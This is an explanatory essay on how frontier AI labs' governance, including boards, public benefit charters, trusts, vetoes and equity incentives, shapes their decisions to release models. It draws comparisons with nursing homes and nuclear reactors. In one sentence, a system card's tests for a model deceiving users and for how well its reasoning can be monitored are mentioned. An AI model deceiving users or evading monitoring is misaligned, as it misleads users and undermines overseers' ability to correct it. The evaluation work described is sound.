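# Does an AI lab's governance structure affect its safety decisions?

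## What is a lab's governance structure, and who decides whether a model is released?

A company's governance structure is the set of rules that determine who appoints and removes its directors, who can block its decisions, and who receives its profits. Usually only investors and their lawyers care about these rules, but they have drawn much wider interest at the frontier AI labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, because a dangerous model could hurt people who never bought anything from its maker. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual structures for this reason. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) trace both choices to the worry that a company that looks only to profit will make unsafe choices whenever they are profitable.

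The other leading labs look more like ordinary technology companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent. Meta builds its models in-house under Mark Zuckerberg, and xAI is part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

Whether these differences change the labs' safety decisions is an open question. Safety decisions here are choices to test, delay, restrict, withhold or release a model, or to change the rules and staffing for such choices. A lab could have a good charter and careless safety practices, or the reverse.

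### What a board does

Stockholders own a corporation, executives run it from day to day, and a board of directors sits between them. The board hires and fires the chief executive, approves budgets and pay, and makes major decisions such as whether to sell the company. It doesn't normally decide which products to launch.

In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the board, which can fire the chief executive. In a startup, the investors usually choose the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms bargain for board seats and shares with special rights, and often end up with most of the votes.

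Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company ahead of their own financial interests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe a norm of maximizing stockholders' wealth in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Under that norm, directors should choose profit over safety if the two truly conflict.

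In practice, ordinary corporate law gives directors wide latitude to delay a model's release. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake acted in good faith, and judges won't second-guess the result. One reason for the rule is that judges know less about the business than the directors do and see the decision with hindsight. Another is that directors who had to pay for every bad decision would stop taking risks. A director of an ordinary company who votes to hold back a model for six months because it might help someone build a weapon is in very little legal danger, since she can argue that a catastrophe would ruin the company too. The pressure to release comes mostly from stockholders, who can replace her and may well want the revenue.

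### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The statute doesn't rank the public benefit above the other two. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

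The duty is also hard to enforce. Customers, safety groups and the general public can't sue over it, because directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a company worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 made a suit much easier to bring, at least in principle. But a stockholder who thinks the company is reckless would still have to spend money on a case that might lower the value of her own shares if she won.

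Anyone who does get to court faces a standard that favors directors. Under the Delaware Code, a director has done her duty if her decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This is close to the business judgment rule, and judges have an extra reason to defer here because they have no standard for weighing stockholders' returns against the good of humanity. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing the two. If she has no conflict, failing to balance them doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says otherwise. This matters because Delaware companies can shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

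The disclosure requirements are also mild. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

The PBC form, then, mainly allows directors to give up profit for safety. It protects them if they do, but the business judgment rule already gave them most of that protection. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think a company can use the public benefit as a pretext and keep pursuing profit, with little in the PBC form to stop it.

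### Who controls the board

The more interesting structures change who picks the directors.

A nonprofit has no owners and can't pay out profits. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and in the United States, state attorneys general police it because it has no stockholders to do so. It can turn down money without wronging any investor, but it can't sell shares, and frontier models cost far more than donors tend to give. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, raised too little, and set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit.

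OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes all of its directors and holds 26% of its equity. A PBC usually has to balance its mission against the interests of shareholders and others affected by its conduct. But according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, the restructuring agreements require the company to consider only its mission when it makes safety and security decisions.

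In a purpose trust, trustees hold property to serve a stated aim rather than enrich named beneficiaries. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of stock that pays nothing and elects a majority of the company's directors, though founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust is a mission guardian in the strict sense because it has power over the company but no claim on its profits. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't quite fit that description, since its stake gains value when OpenAI does. Its directors may not keep the gain, but the Foundation has billions to give away and so still has its own reason to want a high valuation.

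A founder can also keep control by holding shares with many votes while the company sells shares with one vote or none. He can then pick the directors while owning a minority of the company's value, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Anthropic uses a version of this alongside the trust. Its seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of Anthropic stock, only one of which is for sale.

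McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that control of the board matters much more than the purpose in the charter. This seems right, because whoever controls the board chooses the directors, while a stated purpose restrains only directors who already want restraint. It doesn't follow that the directors will behave differently, and in 2024 the two professors thought it was still unclear whether they would.

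### One release, step by step

Most labs now publish a safety framework, which sets the safeguards a model must have based on its dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough for a reader to trace how its rules would apply to a single model.

Staff first run automated tests for three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If they need more evidence, they can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. Testing before a big release now covers much more than these three dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model from September, also covers deception of users and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning,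 and it includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI. It judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. "High" means the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" means it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones.

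The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. He or his designee also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. He can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster."

The board is the last level of oversight and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can observe the process and demand reports. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as able to delay a release until its concerns were resolved, and a later agreement with California's attorney general confirmed that it can halt one. But the framework doesn't require the committee's approval for a release, so the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

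Changes to the rules follow the same sequence: the advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides, with the board above him. The 2025 framework called for a halt to development of any model at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified matching safeguards. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as a model called Astra neared the Critical threshold for hacking, and that the company's new monitoring would add about 20% in computing overhead. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical, the first to reach that level, and announced stronger safeguards for its release. Later that month, the company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

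The rewriting doesn't seem to have changed who makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers readers to the 2025 rules on deployment decisions, and Stokel-Walker described the same chain of decision-making in November.

It is harder to trace who decides on a release at Anthropic. The company has revised its safety framework several times since the first version, which Anthropic (2026) dates to September 2023. The 2025 version of the framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps carry out the policy. The 2026 version adds a role for the board and the trust. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, both must approve a release when the case for it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what rivals'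 models already pose. It is less clear who decides on other releases. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit mandate to defer such decisions to the board.

### Four powers

"Controlling" a lab can mean having any of four different powers, and a board or trust can have one of them without the others.

The power to appoint is the power to choose and remove directors, which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both have. It is a strong power, but it affects model releases only indirectly, through the choice of directors. It also works slowly unless its holder is willing to start a crisis.

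A veto is the power to stop a particular decision. The SSC has one over releases.

The power to be informed means being able to see test results, incident reports and internal disagreements, from people who have reason to tell the truth about them. OpenAI's employees have a little of this power, since they may ask for a summary of a model's results and of the SAG's recommendation. Outsiders have begun to get some too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organizations, including the evaluator METR, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. An assessor's report may embarrass OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides whether to release the model.

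The power to fund belongs to anyone who can supply or refuse the money a lab needs. An investor without a board seat has this power if the lab can't train its next model without another round of investment. OpenAI's chief executive has a smaller version of it inside the company, because under OpenAI's framework he decides how much money and staff the safety work gets.

A veto is worth very little to a body that is not informed, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Call the chance that a model is dangerous *p*. Blocking it makes sense when

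*p* × (harm from a dangerous release) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless delay).

If one release in twenty is dangerous and a committee knows nothing about any particular model, the probability *p* that a given release is dangerous is 0.05. The committee should then block the release only if it thinks a dangerous release is more than nineteen times as bad as a needless delay. The same calculation applies to every model, so a committee that thinks this should block them all, and it wouldn't last long at a company that depends on selling models. If test results raise *p* to 0.5 for one model, the committee can block that model as long as it thinks the harm would be worse than the delay, and allow the others to be released.

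The committee usually gets this information from the executives it is supposed to check. OpenAI's board complained of this kind of problem when it fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. In a statement that Fan and Nguyen quote, the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which hindered its work. The directors had the power to remove him, but by their own account they lacked reliable knowledge of what he was doing.

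### The five labs in December 2026

| Lab | Legal form | Who picks the directors | Who makes the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation picks all of them | The chief executive or his designee; the SSC can halt a release |
| Anthropic | PBC with listed shares | The LTBT elects four of seven; the founders' share dominates the vote for the other three | Management, under its safety framework; the board and the LTBT must approve some decisions |
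| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board; its two founders hold about half the votes | Google's executives |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Stockholders; Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | Meta's executives |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX's stockholders; Musk holds a majority of the votes | SpaceX's executives, under Musk |

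At all five labs, executives normally decide whether to release a model. The labs differ in who could overrule or replace those executives, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have given any such power to a body set up to protect a mission.

### How to tell whether structure mattered

A lab with an unusual governance structure may make a cautious decision for reasons unrelated to that structure. To show that the structure mattered, one must show that the same people, facing the same competition, would have decided differently without it.

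To test whether structure affects a lab's decisions, the people have to stay the same, because cautious founders tend to set up cautious structures. If Anthropic is careful, its Long-Term Benefit Trust may be the cause, or the trust and the care may both come from the founders. Competition also has to stay the same, because it affects labs' decisions whatever their structure, and because release rules can depend on what rivals do. For example, OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Finally, the decision has to come out differently, because a committee has no effect if it only approves what the chief executive was going to do anyway.

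OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to establish that a lab's governance structure affected a release decision. OpenAI had a committee that could halt a release, but a chief executive with no committee above him might also have withheld the model only weeks after a security breach had led the company to start rewriting its safety rules.

The test can also mislead in the other direction, because a veto that nobody has ever used may still work if executives drop the plans they expect it to stop. Outsiders can't tell such a veto from one that everyone ignores. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well such a company is governed, because the law doesn't require it to make much public.

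The most useful evidence comes from open fights between management and the body charged with protecting a lab's mission, and from changes of structure at a lab whose leaders and competitors stay the same. OpenAI has had something close to each. Its nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, and the company changed its legal form in October 2025, when he was back in charge.

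## Why might owning shares lead people to hurry a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their structures mainly to weaken owners' financial motive to hurry a release. Someone who owns part of a lab gets richer when the lab earns more, and a lab usually earns more if it releases a model before its rivals do. If the model then causes a disaster, most of the victims will own no part of the lab. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality.

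The amount the lab itself can lose is also limited. If a court orders a company to pay more than it has, the company goes bankrupt and the victims never get the rest. Its stockholders have limited liability, so their shares can become worthless, but they don't have to pay the company's debts with their own money or property.

### A worked example

Imagine a lab worth $100 billion that is deciding whether to test a model for a few more months. The delay would cost it $2 billion. It would also cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.6 percentage points. The expected savings are:

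Society: 0.006 × $1 trillion = $6 billion

The lab: 0.006 × $100 billion = $0.6 billion

Society should want the delay, which saves $6 billion and costs $2 billion. The cost to society is probably even lower, because customers who can't buy this model will spend some of the money on something else. But the delay would cost the lab $2 billion and save it only $0.6 billion. An employee or investor who holds 0.1% of the lab would lose $2 million from the delay and save $0.6 million, so she is $1.4 million better off if the lab releases the model now.

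She would also bear some of the damage as a member of society, but her share would be small. If the accident did equal damage to each of the world's eight billion people, it would cost her $125, and the delay would save her 75 cents on average. But if the accident killed everyone, skipping the delay would mean accepting an extra 0.6% chance of death for $1.4 million. Many people would refuse, although workers in dangerous jobs take on risk for much less.

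The example assumes that the accident would bankrupt the lab, which may overstate the lab's losses. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm and that the lab was at fault, which could be very hard if, for example, a terrorist had used the model to help design a pathogen. If the lab expected to lose only a tenth of its value, the delay would save it $60 million.

If an accident would ruin the lab, a delay benefits stockholders financially only if it lowers the chance of ruin by more percentage points than the percentage of the lab's value that it costs. In this example, the delay lowers the chance of ruin by 0.6 percentage points but costs 2% of the lab's value, so stockholders would lose money on average by waiting.

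Disclosures to investors also focus on investors' losses rather than on harm to other people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential shareholders, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it barely covers the risks to everyone else, and he wants a second document that does. A prospectus is meant to tell investors what could happen to their money, so this isn't good evidence that Anthropic is callous. But someone who prices the stock from the filing will count a catastrophe mostly as a loss to Anthropic.

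Shares may affect people's beliefs about risk more than their willingness to accept it, since few people would knowingly trade a higher chance of catastrophe for $1.4 million. Nobody can measure whether three more months of testing would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points or by 0.006, and someone with $100 million of stock has an incentive to believe the smaller number.

### Why options reward risk more than stock does

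Startups often pay people in options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a set price, known as the strike price. If the share ends up above the strike price, the holder buys it and keeps the difference. If it ends up below, she doesn't buy and loses nothing more. Her payoff is

max(share price − strike price, 0).

Suppose a share is worth $100 and an option lets its holder buy one for $100. A careful plan will certainly raise the share price to $105. A rash plan has an even chance of raising it to $150 or cutting it to $50. A stockholder should prefer the careful plan, since the rash one leaves her with $100 on average. The option holder gains $5 from the careful plan and an average of $25 from the rash one, which pays her $50 half the time and nothing the other half. So the option holder does better on average under the plan that is worse for stockholders.

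Options also change the calculation for the imaginary lab. Suppose the delay costs only $0.3 billion instead of $2 billion. The stockholders now want the delay, because it costs them 30 cents per $100 share and saves them 60. An employee with an option to buy at $90 has only $10 per share to lose, so cutting the chance of an accident saves her only about 6 cents, while the delay still costs her almost 30. She should want the lab to release the model, even though its stockholders would rather wait.

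This effect fades as the share price rises. An employee who can buy a $100 share for $1 has $99 to lose, so her interests are almost the same as a stockholder's. Options that a lab granted years ago, before its value rose many times over, are probably like this, so the worry applies more to recent ones. How much options change what executives do is a separate question, which researchers have studied in other industries.

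Stock has a milder version of the same feature, since its price can't fall below zero either, however many people the company harms.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had a rule that weakened investors' incentive to hurry a release. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how investors, including Microsoft, agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also promised that licenses for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that beats humans at most economically valuable work, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors. Its website advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation."

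A cap on investors' returns removes the reward for extreme success, and so some of the reason to gamble. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and can take out at most $100 billion. A careful strategy will earn her $80 billion. A reckless one has an even chance of earning $300 billion or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless strategy is worth $150 billion on average, so she prefers it. The cap lowers that average to $50 billion, so she prefers the careful one.

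But a cap on profits reduces the incentive to hurry only if investors expect their returns to reach it. At the highest multiple, 100, the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in 2023 could have grown to $1 trillion before the cap applied. Until then, another dollar of profit was worth as much to an OpenAI investor as to an investor anywhere else. A lower multiple would have limited returns sooner. Still, it is hard to believe that the cap made anyone less eager to release a particular chatbot.

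On paper, the cap took away a financial reason for investors to gamble but gave one to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's claim on everything above the caps resembled an option with a very high strike price, which would pay out only if OpenAI succeeded beyond almost anyone's expectations.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock, so investors now keep their share of any gain, however large. The OpenAI Foundation traded its claim on extreme gains for a stake that has value at any share price, so it now loses money whenever the stock falls. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year.

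Removing the profit cap changed incentives most in the case the cap was meant for, where one company builds AI so capable that it earns many trillions of dollars. It probably changed the incentives around an ordinary release much less. But investors do seem to have cared about the cap. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, OpenAI defended its restructuring by saying that donations and capped profits couldn't cover the enormous cost of its research. If the cap had been too remote to matter, it wouldn't have deterred much investment.

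### Amoral drift

The chapter takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to describe how public companies tend to drop their social commitments over time, even when many of their stockholders share those commitments.

Suppose a company avoids a profitable but polluting process, and a bidder who would use it offers a high price for everyone's shares. Each small stockholder knows that her own decision won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so she doesn't feel responsible for the pollution and sells, as do the others. The directors expect this, so they adopt the polluting process themselves to keep the share price too high for a bidder to profit. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximize the value of the shares, so a company can adopt such a process even without a bidder.

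Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter fits this pattern fairly well. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit charter is supposed to let directors refuse such an offer for the public's sake.

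A hostile bidder poses little threat to OpenAI or Anthropic, because buying up the ordinary stock wouldn't give anyone control of the board. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter accepts that the labs have weakened their stockholders, but argues that stockholders were the wrong group to guard against.

The chapter argues that the real danger comes from "superstakeholders," employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in a lab's future profits and whom the lab can't do without. Startups can't pay scarce researchers or cloud companies entirely in cash, and banks don't like lending to them, so startups pay partly in equity. A researcher on a fixed salary gains little if the company triples in value and may lose her job if it fails, so she should prefer that it play safe. A supplier waiting for payment has the same preference. Once they hold equity, both gain from the risky strategies that venture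 capital firms like, where one or two huge successes pay for all the failures. They also have much more power than a venture capital firm, because researchers can leave and suppliers can cut off the lab's computing power. The chapter uses this to explain why OpenAI's board failed to get rid of Sam Altman in 2023, though it acknowledges that its account of what happened is speculative.

This description of incentives is persuasive, but it is much harder to show that equity has caused a lab to drift toward profit. A lab could move that way because its rivals do, or because its leaders come to believe that only the richest lab will have any influence over how AI turns out. Employees could back a chief executive because they like him. Separating these explanations would require a lab that paid the same people entirely in cash, and no frontier lab does.

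The chapter's proposed remedies would test this idea if a lab adopted them. A lab could pay staff in performance share units, which turn into more shares after three years if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it doesn't. A board that has already drifted would judge safety generously, so the chapter proposes that an outside body like Anthropic's trust measure it instead. Three years is also too short if the danger appears in ten, and few researchers would accept a job that made them wait a decade to be paid.

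Another proposal is to pay people in cash raised by selling unusual kinds of bonds. The company wouldn't have to repay some of these bonds if it met its social goals. Others would turn into stock if the founders abandoned the mission, which would shrink everyone else's share of the company. According to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy them. The proposal looks hopeless now because of the sums involved. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, far more than lenders willing to lose money for humanity's sake could offer.

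### Shares and the company's survival

Owning shares can give people a reason to be careful, because stockholders lose everything if their company collapses. The worked example already includes this incentive, valuing the lab's interest in its own survival at $0.6 billion, but the incentive doesn't cover the other $5.4 billion.

That gap shrinks as labs grow. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic's stock market debut valued it at about $1.5 trillion. A company that size could in principle pay for the whole $1 trillion accident, and if its owners expected a court to make it pay, they would have reason to care about all of the damage. This is a point in favor of combining ownership with strict liability, but it doesn't help with the worst cases, since no company can compensate the victims of a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity.

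How long people hold their shares also matters. A stockholder who plans to sell next year may be able to leave the buyer with the loss from a later accident, because buyers usually can't see a lab's internal test results. If they could see the accident coming, they would offer her less. Anthropic's listing came with lockups, periods when insiders can't sell, which Canelakes puts at 365 days for the founders and 180 days for most other holders. If a danger takes five years to appear, those lockups will have ended, and the loss will fall on whoever owns the stock then.

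According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder keeps a say in the special share as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. A founder could therefore give up 98% of that stake and still help control the votes. Doing so would weaken the motive to hurry a release, but it would weaken the financial reason to keep the company alive just as much.

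### Customers who pay for safety

Safety can also be good for business. A bank doesn't want a model that leaks its data or deletes its files, so a lab with a reputation for care can win contracts over a less careful competitor. This gives shareholders a reason to want the kinds of safety that customers value, though safety includes more than that.

But the bank is paying for its own safety. It has no more reason than anyone else to pay for a filter that stops strangers from getting help with a biological weapon, and the filter may annoy it by blocking harmless questions. Some customers would rather have fewer safeguards. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that open Chinese models will probably tell users whatever they want, and wondered whether American labs would rethink their guardrails in response.

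Anthropic seems to recognize the conflict in its prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company warns there that safety measures may slow it against its competitors and affect its revenue growth. The training delay is an example of a lab giving up time for security. But Anthropic would lose a valuable asset if someone stole a model, so a company interested only in profit might have waited too. A delay that protected only outsiders would be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

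Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the company presumably expects investors wouldn't like to hear it, which is some evidence against the view that safety measures earn back what they cost.

### Pledges to give the money away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity in the company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, and the prospectus repeats it. Canelakes cites an estimate that the pledged shares are worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83. The promise covers only their personal equity in Anthropic, although some reports say it covers all their wealth. It isn't legally binding, and the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom.

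If they keep their word, they would still have about $28 billion between them at the offering price, or $4 billion each on average. More importantly, giving away a fixed fraction of one's shares shrinks the losses and the savings from a delay by the same proportion. In the worked example, if the holder of 0.1% gives away 80% of her stake, the delay costs her $400,000 and saves her $120,000. She still comes out ahead if the lab doesn't wait, but her conscience now has to outweigh $280,000 instead of $1.4 million.

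This probably makes a difference to some people, and more to a founder who has nothing left he wants to buy. But the money still motivates him somewhat even after he promises it to charity. A founder who wants to cure diseases or help workers who lose their jobs to AI can do more if the stock goes up, and he can tell himself that a delay hurts the poor.

Anthropic's giving creates the same problem. The company has put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, and Canelakes reports that its board may add another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in its value. Employees who pledge shares to charity get matching gifts of stock. This giving may do a lot of good, but it also gives even unselfish people at Anthropic a reason to care about the share price.

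The founders seem to have designed the pledge to address inequality rather than to slow down releases. Sataua quotes Amodei's essay on the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society."

### Sam Altman and the meaning of "no equity"

For years, Altman was the standard example of a lab leader without a financial motive. He has repeatedly said that he owns no direct stake in OpenAI. In May 2026, testifying in Musk's lawsuit against the company, he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). In an interview that *Vanity Fair* published in October, he again said he had no direct equity and called the Y Combinator interest a "tiny, tiny sliver" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*).

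Altman has much more money in OpenAI's business partners. A document from the same trial showed that he held more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its new structure, counts roughly nine such companies. His largest holding is about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. He also owns part of the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. State attorneys general and a congressional committee have taken an interest in these dealings.

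Shares in a supplier create a slightly different motive from shares in OpenAI. They reward Altman when OpenAI spends more on chips and electricity, even if it overpays and earns less. This gives him an interest in OpenAI's growth, but the link to any particular release is weak. Helion's value depends far more on whether its reactors work than on whether a model comes out in March or June. The holdings are better evidence of a possible conflict of interest over contracts than of a motive to skip safety tests.

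Altman's account of his motives may matter more. He told *Vanity Fair* that there was nothing more he wanted to buy. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true," then spoke of having the most interesting and impactful job in the world and of leaving a mark. He also said he regretted turning down stock, because people had found his refusal suspicious. He said OpenAI would put its mission first if it ever conflicted with returns, even if the shares fell as a result.

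Someone with these motives could be very careful, since a catastrophe would ruin his legacy, or in a great hurry, since few people will remember whoever finished second. Either way, shares would have little to do with it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *openai president discloses his stake in the company is worth 30b* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, holds a stake worth about $30 billion. If stock were the main cause of haste, Altman should be noticeably more cautious than Brockman, and no such difference is obvious from outside.

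## What happened in other industries when ownership or pay changed?

Altman and Brockman are only two people, and five labs are too few to test statistically whether ownership affects caution. In other industries, researchers have followed thousands of nursing homes and about a hundred nuclear reactors through changes of owner, and have compared product recalls and bank losses under chief executives who were paid differently.

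Nursing home patients seem to have died more often after private equity firms took over, but nuclear reactors seem to have become somewhat safer when their owners had more to gain from running them well. The most likely reason for the difference is that a reactor's owner loses a lot of money when something goes wrong, and a nursing home's owner usually doesn't.

### Nursing homes and hospitals

Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money that the companies must repay, and usually hope to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of American nursing homes raised patients' mortality by 11%.

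The study covers about 12,400 nursing homes and 4.2 million of their short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the homes. All the homes already operated for profit, so the study is about what happens when a profit motive gets stronger. It counts deaths during the stay or in the 90 days afterward.

The simplest method compares the change in deaths at nursing homes after private equity firms bought them with the change at homes they didn't buy. The increase it finds is only about 2%. But the buyers also admitted healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. So Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home close to where they live. In the records, living near a private equity home had no relation to how sick a patient was. They could therefore estimate the effect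 on patients who went to such a home because of its location, and the estimate rose to 11%.

The estimated increase in deaths rose from 2% to 11% when the method changed, which deserves some suspicion, although the reason for the change is good. After the sales, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. That seems a small cut to explain so many deaths. Quality ratings also fell, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The buyers chose larger, urban homes with better-paying patients, so the result may not apply to homes they didn't buy. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated 20,150 deaths over twelve years, but that total depends on a similar adjustment for which patients went to which homes.

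Several other studies support the finding. In *Care or Profit?*, Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 studies of nursing homes and linked private equity to more violations, hospitalizations and deaths, though some kinds of care improved. Another team compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 293 similar hospitals. The purchases led to seven more deaths per 10,000 emergency visits by Medicare patients, a rise of 13%, according to Miller in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. Spending on emergency room salaries fell by 18%.

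But the pattern isn't universal. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* cites hospital studies with mixed results, including lower mortality among some Medicare patients. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) compared 24,397 patients whose doctors' practices had new private equity owners with about 122,000 matched patients. It found no meaningful change in hospital admissions and slightly fewer emergency visits. The study followed patients for only a year and a half after each sale, which may be too short for neglect of a chronic disease to show.

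### Nuclear reactors

Starting in the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities whose prices the states regulated to companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the transfers, although some people had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money.

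An earlier version, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives the size of the changes. Malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power fell by 17%, fires fell by 46%, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took 35% fewer serious enforcement actions. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but the data rule out a moderate increase. The reactors were also producing more electricity at the time, which created more chances for something to go wrong.

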